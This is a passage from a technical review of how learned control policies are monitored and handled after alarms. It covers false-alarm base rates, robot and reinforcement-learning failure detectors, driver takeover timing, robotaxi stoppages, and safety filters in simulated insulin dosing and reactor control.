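| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

Many test sets contain about as many failures as successes, so a detector that performs very well on them may still raise mostly false alarms in daily use, where failures may be much rarer. Reducing false alarms then helps more than catching the last few shifts. If shifts occur in 1% of episodes, detecting every shift would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%.

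Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If both have the rates above and make independent errors, 78% of their joint alarms are correct, but they catch only 90% of the shifts. In practice their errors are often related, so the gain is smaller. Accepting an alarm from either detector catches more shifts, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that this could increase false alarms.

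The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the consequences of each one. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues' *RESCUE* (2026), each alarm stopped a simulated robot and restarted the task. Even with an ideal detector, the unnecessary restarts would outweigh the benefit of ending failures early if false alarms occurred in more than 2.0–3.3% of cases.

### Detectors for reinforcement learning

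Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander controlled by a policy trained by trial and error. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of change, introduced at step 166 of 500. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each change. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of changed steps. The delay is measured with a separate threshold set on normal data, and runs without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps.

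| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Some readings set to zero | Recent patterns | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine repeats one command | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
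| Larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradually larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The "recent patterns" detector uses summaries of the latest readings, such as their average, spread and trend. It caught most sensor faults immediately. Changes in how the lander moved were much harder to detect. Delayed readings were difficult because each one was a normal reading from a few steps earlier, so density scores showed nothing unusual.

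The dynamics model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest error on a set of normal steps, and the error on many changed steps didn't exceed it. It never raised an alarm for the change that affected only the main engine. For larger movements in general, the detector of recent patterns had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly below the dynamics model's for the same change, but took only 27 steps to raise an alarm. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that an alarm will come in time.

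Detection also depends on the size of the change. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.608, only slightly better than guessing, when movements were 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when they were more than twice the normal size. CUSUM, which in theory suits lasting shifts, averaged 0.495 over all nine changes, no better than chance.

These results come from one policy in one simple simulator. The researchers chose the changes and their timing, although the detectors had learned only from normal runs. For the first four rows and the delayed-readings row, they altered the recordings after the runs, so the policy never reacted to the false readings.

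### Failure detectors for robots

Detectors for robot policies usually try to predict whether a run will fail, since an unfamiliar scene may be harmless. A common measure is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of failures flagged + share of successes not flagged)

FAIL-Detect, a system by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent score comes from a network that turns familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up further from zero, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

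They tested it on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, with a bump that raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the towel and spill tasks with real robots. Both averages use whichever score did best in each case, so a user who had to choose a score in advance would probably get worse results. The real-robot figures also come from only 50 runs, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

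The SAFE detector (*SAFE*, 2025) learns from both successes and failures, using the internal features of vision-language-action models. It is meant to work on tasks for which it has no examples. The table shows AUROC averaged over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark. The methods behind the other scores also had access to failures.

| Score | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
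| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Random-network gap | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Distance to similar examples | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.814 | 0.780 |

All five did worse on new tasks, but SAFE's performance fell the least. The new tasks came from the same benchmarks and used the same robot models, so the result is weaker evidence about a new kind of robot or workplace. SAFE's tests also included a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In the paper's examples of failure, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper.

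Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing details such as block size and the chair's starting position. FIPER flagged 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run time, but it also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a threshold that has a conformal guarantee, false alarms fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of failures, on average after 47% of the maximum run time.

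These times count from the start of a run, so they don't show how long before a failure the alarm came. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* counts an alarm as early if it comes before the fastest successful run of the same task would have finished. On a set of ten long tasks, its monitor caught 48% of failures early and raised early false alarms in 7.3% of successful runs. Without updates, it caught 39% of failures early and raised early false alarms in 9.0% of successful runs. Even an early alarm may come too late to correct the failure.

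*ActProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the policy's planned movements. It raised alarms before failures became visible, and its AUROC for early detection on new tasks was 9% higher than that of earlier methods. Other monitors may raise alarms much later. For example, the one in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them.

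Some agents fail with little warning in their behaviour. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, CURA's monitor detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several computer programs, where failing agents often struggled for a long time. It detected 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly, with nothing unusual.

### Could a timer do as well?

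Robot runs usually stop as soon as the task succeeds, while failed runs continue until time runs out. An alarm that sounds after a fixed time can therefore separate failures from successes without observing the robot. If 90% of successes finish within 20 steps and every failure lasts 40, an alarm at step 21 has a balanced accuracy of 95%.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calibrated such a timer the same way as FIPER and compared the two on Römer and colleagues' recorded runs. The last column covers only runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time, where a timer scores 50% by definition.

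| Task | FIPER | Timer | FIPER, runs still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 71.2% | 97.1% | 53.3% |
| Folding a rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 66.9% |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9% | 100.0% | Too few runs |

The timer matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, but its alarms came late. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, the timer was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. FIPER therefore seems to provide some information that a timer doesn't, but much less than its accuracy over whole runs suggests.

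To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated runs of a single robot policy. The timer's balanced accuracy was 50% when every run had the same length and 96.5% when runs stopped at success. They also calculated that run length alone could give an accuracy of at least 76% in 21 of 25 published sets of runs.

A similar effect occurred in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark. One score distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812 even in normal runs. They therefore compared changed steps with normal steps from the same point in a run, and the score's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

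Differences in task difficulty are another source of error, because a detector can look accurate when it mainly recognises difficult tasks. In one set of runs released with *SAFE*, a predictor that had only each task's failure rate in other runs reached an AUROC of 0.843.

Li and colleagues also tested whether camera images improve a monitor that already has the robot's position and movements. In 1,248 new simulated runs, images raised AUROC by 0.0035, a detectable gain but far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as practically useful. They conclude that nobody has yet established that visual monitors give useful early warning. Their result leaves open whether images would help more in tasks where the important change is visible only to a camera.

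### Checking a policy before it leaves the simulator

Engineers often train walking robots in simulation and need to know whether a policy is ready for the real machine. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of actions. Training rewards the networks for accuracy on data from the normal simulator and penalizes them for fitting data from a simulator with altered mass or friction, so they disagree about such conditions.

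The engineers then record the real robot under an existing safe policy and measure how much the networks disagree on those recordings. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they hold back the new policy, widen the range of simulated conditions, train further and repeat the check.

The engineers used ten such recordings from a four-legged ANYmal robot. A policy trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's mass failed the check. After training with up to 3 kilograms, it passed, and the engineers repeated the process for friction. The robot then completed all its 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and polished stone without failure, with a 3-kilogram load to test the wider range.

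The study doesn't report testing the policy that failed the check on the real robot, so it is unclear whether the check prevented an accident or only delayed a policy that would have worked. In simulation, where such tests are safe, lower disagreement was associated with better performance in the new conditions.

The researchers also knew which properties to vary, changed only one at a time, and had trained for a range that included the real load. An unexpected fault, such as a loose joint, might not increase the disagreement. The recordings came from a different policy, so they may not include the states that the new policy reaches by its own actions. The robot needs a monitor that keeps running after deployment to detect those states.

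## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a better action is available and there is still time to take it. In real-car tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted their drivers to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average, so most would have reacted too late. Delay also removes options, since a car that can pull over with 300 metres to spare can only brake once 30 metres remain.

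There are four main responses to an alarm:

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hold | A safe state within reach | Stopping blocks traffic or delays treatment |
| Use a simple rule or current practice | A rule that works in the new situation | The rule was written for other conditions |
| Hand over to a person | Someone alert and informed, with enough time | The person is slow, sleepy or overloaded |
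| Filter out unsafe actions and continue | A model that predicts what each action will do | The model is wrong, or the policy proposes nothing safe |

A system can combine responses to an alarm. For example, a car may slow down while it prompts the driver to take over, and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

### When to switch

Switching to a fallback makes sense if

expected loss of the learned policy, given the alarm > expected loss of the fallback, given the alarm + cost of switching

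Stopping is safe for a delivery robot on a quiet pavement but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The figures here are invented. In both cases 16% of alarms are right, as in the earlier example of a rare-shift detector. Continuing after an alarm loses 200 points on average if the alarm is right and none if it is false.

| | Delivery robot | Car in the fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from continuing | 0.16 × 200 = 32 | 0.16 × 200 = 32 |
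| Expected loss from stopping | 5 | 60 |
| Cost of switching | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

The robot should stop after an alarm if more than 3% of alarms are correct, but the car should stop only if more than about 31% are. If a better detector raised the share of correct alarms to 49%, continuing would lose 98 points on average, and the car should stop too.

A better fallback can help as much as a better detector. Suppose the car can pull over onto the hard shoulder. It loses 5 points if the alarm is false and 40 if the alarm is right, because fog that confuses the policy may also hide the edge of the road. The expected loss is 10.6 points, or 11.6 including the loss from switching, which is much less than the expected loss from continuing or stopping in the lane.

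These losses are hard to estimate because the policy's own value estimates are least reliable in the situations that set off alarms. The figures have to come from incident records, tests of the fallback or expert judgement. In medicine, there may be no neutral option. Withholding a vasopressor from a patient in septic shock is a treatment decision, and keeping the last dose becomes riskier as the patient's condition changes.

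### When stopping causes harm

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Early in its deployment, the company had set its cars to request human confirmation as a precaution, which had worked in smaller power cuts. After the backlog of requests in December, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

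Requests for help can overwhelm remote staff because cars running the same policy meet the same shift at the same time. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 15. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait another 15 minutes. A commentary from Stanford CIS says that some robotaxis were blocking others during the actual power cut, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so an emergency can cut cars off from the staff who are supposed to help them.

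On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Some passengers got out in traffic and there were minor collisions, but police said nobody was hurt. The cause was apparently a technical fault rather than an unfamiliar scene, but a stop after a shift alarm could have the same consequences.

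Regulators have begun to hold companies responsible for some of these problems. California will penalise companies whose robotaxis block emergency services for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Texas will require companies to have emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

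A company can also withdraw its cars from a setting before they get into trouble there. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its motorways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo then suspended motorway driving nationwide. It also issued a recall, with a software update, to address problems with closed motorway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. Staying off motorways avoids the closed lanes, but the cars can still meet police directing traffic on local roads.

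### Handing over to a person

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on drivers taking over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, too, some drivers usually take far longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver will fail the slower ones.

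Drivers also need time to act once they have control. Experiments often allow seven seconds in total, which some of the reviewed studies found too short. From the studies that recommended a time limit, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a margin of 6 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 290 metres in that time. Filos and colleagues measured the uncertainty signal four seconds before simulated crashes, which would leave a driver less than half the recommended time.

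But asking as early as possible isn't always best, because drivers may see no danger yet and think the request is a false alarm. The best timing may also depend on the goal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

Much of this research uses driving simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) instead analyses 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers had to supervise the system throughout. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so many of these drivers were already paying attention.

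In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was smaller in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. This shows that danger often continues to grow after a person takes control, so a safety system shouldn't treat the handover as the end of the emergency. It doesn't show that the takeovers made driving more dangerous, since the gap was already closing and nobody knows what the system would have done.

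Relying on a system for long periods can also make people worse at stepping in. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites research showing that long, passive supervision can make drivers sleepier and less ready to take over. This problem may grow as the policy improves, because a supervisor who is rarely needed gets little practice.

If only 16% of alarms are right, a person sees about five false ones for every real one and may start to ignore the alarms. Tired staff may also stop using an accurate tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which emergency doctors used an AI tool less as their shifts went on.

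One remedy is to depend less on a single busy person. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a hospital study of an alert that called the rapid response team automatically. The alerts were associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths among inpatients. This is encouraging, but an association can't establish that the alerts prevented deaths. Such a team can also examine the patient before deciding what to do, while a driver may have only seconds to act.

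### Safe in training, unsafe on new patients

A filter lets the learned policy keep choosing actions but blocks or discourages those that look dangerous. Researchers call this shielding. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested it on simulated diabetes treatment.

The researchers began with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximise reward while keeping the average of a separate measure of harm below a limit. They applied each one to three forms of diabetes treatment (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) in children, adolescents and adults, which gave 72 combinations.

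The policies learned by trial and error in a simulator, not from patient records, so the study is only indirect evidence about offline learning. Each policy trained on a single virtual patient for five million steps of five minutes, or about 48 simulated years. At each step, the policy received information such as the glucose reading, recent insulin and upcoming meals, and recommended an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate. The researchers then tested the policy, without retraining, on nine other virtual patients of the same age group. These patients absorbed and responded to insulin differently, but the policy couldn't observe these differences directly.

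The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The second was a risk index, which rises as glucose becomes too low or too high. The researchers wanted more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with 83–89% time in range, but all seven missed both on the new patients, with 74–78%. The eighth, PCPO, reached 37% on the training patients, so its poor results on new patients are weak evidence about the effect of the shift.

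### How the filter predicts an action's outcome

The filter has a separate model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. The model contains several small neural networks, each representing a typical response pattern. For a new patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best reproduces the patient's recent readings, then uses that mixture to predict glucose over the next two hours. Like the task estimates in meta-reinforcement learning, the mixture adapts to the patient while the networks stay unchanged.

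What the filter does depends on the current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and pushes the policy to recommend carbohydrate, whatever the model predicts.
- Between 60 and 80, it switches the predictions off, because small errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- At 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most, pairs each with every possible amount of carbohydrate, and predicts the result of each pair.

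The filter flags a pair if predicted glucose falls below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180. It then changes the policy's probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^M

M is 0 for unflagged actions and −5, −10 or −15 for flagged ones, depending on the algorithm. Suppose the policy gives a flagged dose a 60% chance and a safer dose 40%. With M at −5, the chance of the flagged dose falls to about 1%, so the filter doesn't rule it out. If the filter flags every dose it checks, their relative probabilities stay the same, but unchecked doses become more likely.

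The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to time in range on new patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
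| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The 13–14% gain that the paper highlights for strong algorithms is for PPO-Lag and CPO in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The average gain across all 24 results is 5.6 points. PCPO gained little because the filter can only choose among the policy's proposals, and these were mostly poor. Without a pump, three algorithms kept glucose in range for longer but made it more variable, perhaps because emergency carbohydrate raises it suddenly.

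The filter intervened in 17–34% of decisions, so it was a regular part of the treatment, not just an emergency measure. It also made the tests run about 30 to 40 times slower. That slowdown may be acceptable for one decision every five minutes, but probably not for a robot that acts ten times a second.

### Fixed rules as a fallback

Kwon and colleagues also tried a filter with fixed rules similar to the safety features of insulin pumps. It gave carbohydrate when glucose was below 70, blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, and forced a dose when glucose was above 250 and little insulin was still active. The table shows results for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, from a slightly different calculation in which the predictive filter's gain is 7.1 points instead of 8.1.

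| | No filter | Fixed rules | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Risk index | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

The rules prevented most low readings but caused many high ones. A forced insulin dose could push glucose too low, and the carbohydrate given in response could then push it too high again. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the rules don't account for what will happen an hour later.

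However, low glucose is the more immediate danger, and the rules sometimes reduced it most. With CPO, they cut low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the predictive filter cut them only to 5.5%. The choice of fallback therefore depends on how much worse a low reading is than a high one.

These rules overrode single actions and left the rest to the learned policy. A complete conventional treatment plan might do better, but it would have to start from the condition the policy had left the patient in. For instance, a sepsis protocol might suit most patients on a ward but not a patient the policy had given too little fluid for 12 hours. Tests of a fallback should therefore start from the situations in which alarms occur.

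### When the filter's own model is wrong

Kwon and colleagues prove that the filter works if its predictions are accurate enough. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the next two hours. If the filter rejects any action with

lowest predicted glucose < 70 + ε

then an action that passes will keep glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL.

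In the main accuracy test, the model's typical error was about 4.4 mg/dL, so this margin looks generous. But on unseen patients, even after adapting to each one, its average error was much larger:

| Average error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the margin. If the model predicts that the glucose of a child with type 1 diabetes will fall to a low of 85, the action passes. If that prediction is 30 too high, the child's glucose falls to 55, close to the 54 that counts as severely low. Adapting to the patient reduced the error by only 1–10%.

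The proof therefore offers little assurance for these groups, even though the filter improved average results. The filter may still have helped because a model can rank two doses correctly while predicting both outcomes badly. The published results combine the age groups, so they don't show whether children benefited as much as adults.

Kwon and colleagues point out that unannounced meals or sudden stress could cause larger prediction errors. The filter doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, but it could compare each prediction with the glucose reading that follows and widen its margin when the errors grow. This takes time, though, and a wider margin may leave no acceptable action. The system would then need another fallback that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a doctor.

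### Correcting every action

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a system can adjust every action slightly. Durkin and colleagues did this in their simulated plastics reactor. A neural network estimated the cost of each action, defined as how far the reactor's temperature and polymer concentration would be from their targets. The system then moved the policy's action towards a lower cost:

corrected action = proposed action − η × slope of the cost

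For example, if the cost is (a − 4)² and the policy outputs a = 2, the slope is −4. With η = 0.25, the corrected action is 3, halfway to the best action, 4.

The researchers designed the network so that its cost estimates, plotted against the action, always form a single bowl, with no false low points where a correction could get stuck. This made the estimates less accurate than an ordinary network's, with an average error of 2.20 instead of 0.47, but the corrections worked better. The two networks often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. A model can therefore predict costs well from the reactor's state and still produce poor corrections.

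The table shows average scores, where 0 is the worst run in the records and 100 the best.

| Policy | Start-up | Change to lower concentration | Change to higher concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Cloning with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

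The correction helped the weak policy far more than the strong one, whereas the diabetes filter did little for the weakest policy. The results differ because a correction can create an action the policy would never have proposed. For implicit Q-learning, the correction slightly lowered the average score at start-up but raised the worst run's score from 72.7 to 81.1. An operator who mainly wants to avoid bad runs might accept a slightly lower average.

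Durkin and colleagues call the method a safety layer, but its cost function measures only distance from the targets. In this reactor, the reaction can run out of control at about 365 kelvin, only 10 to 15 kelvin above the target temperatures. The cost function rises steadily with distance, so it gives no special weight to that limit.

The cost network learned from the same records as the policies, so in a reactor with a weaker cooling system, both could be wrong in the same way. If the best action in the example were now 1 instead of 4, the correction would still move the action from 2 to 3, further from 1.
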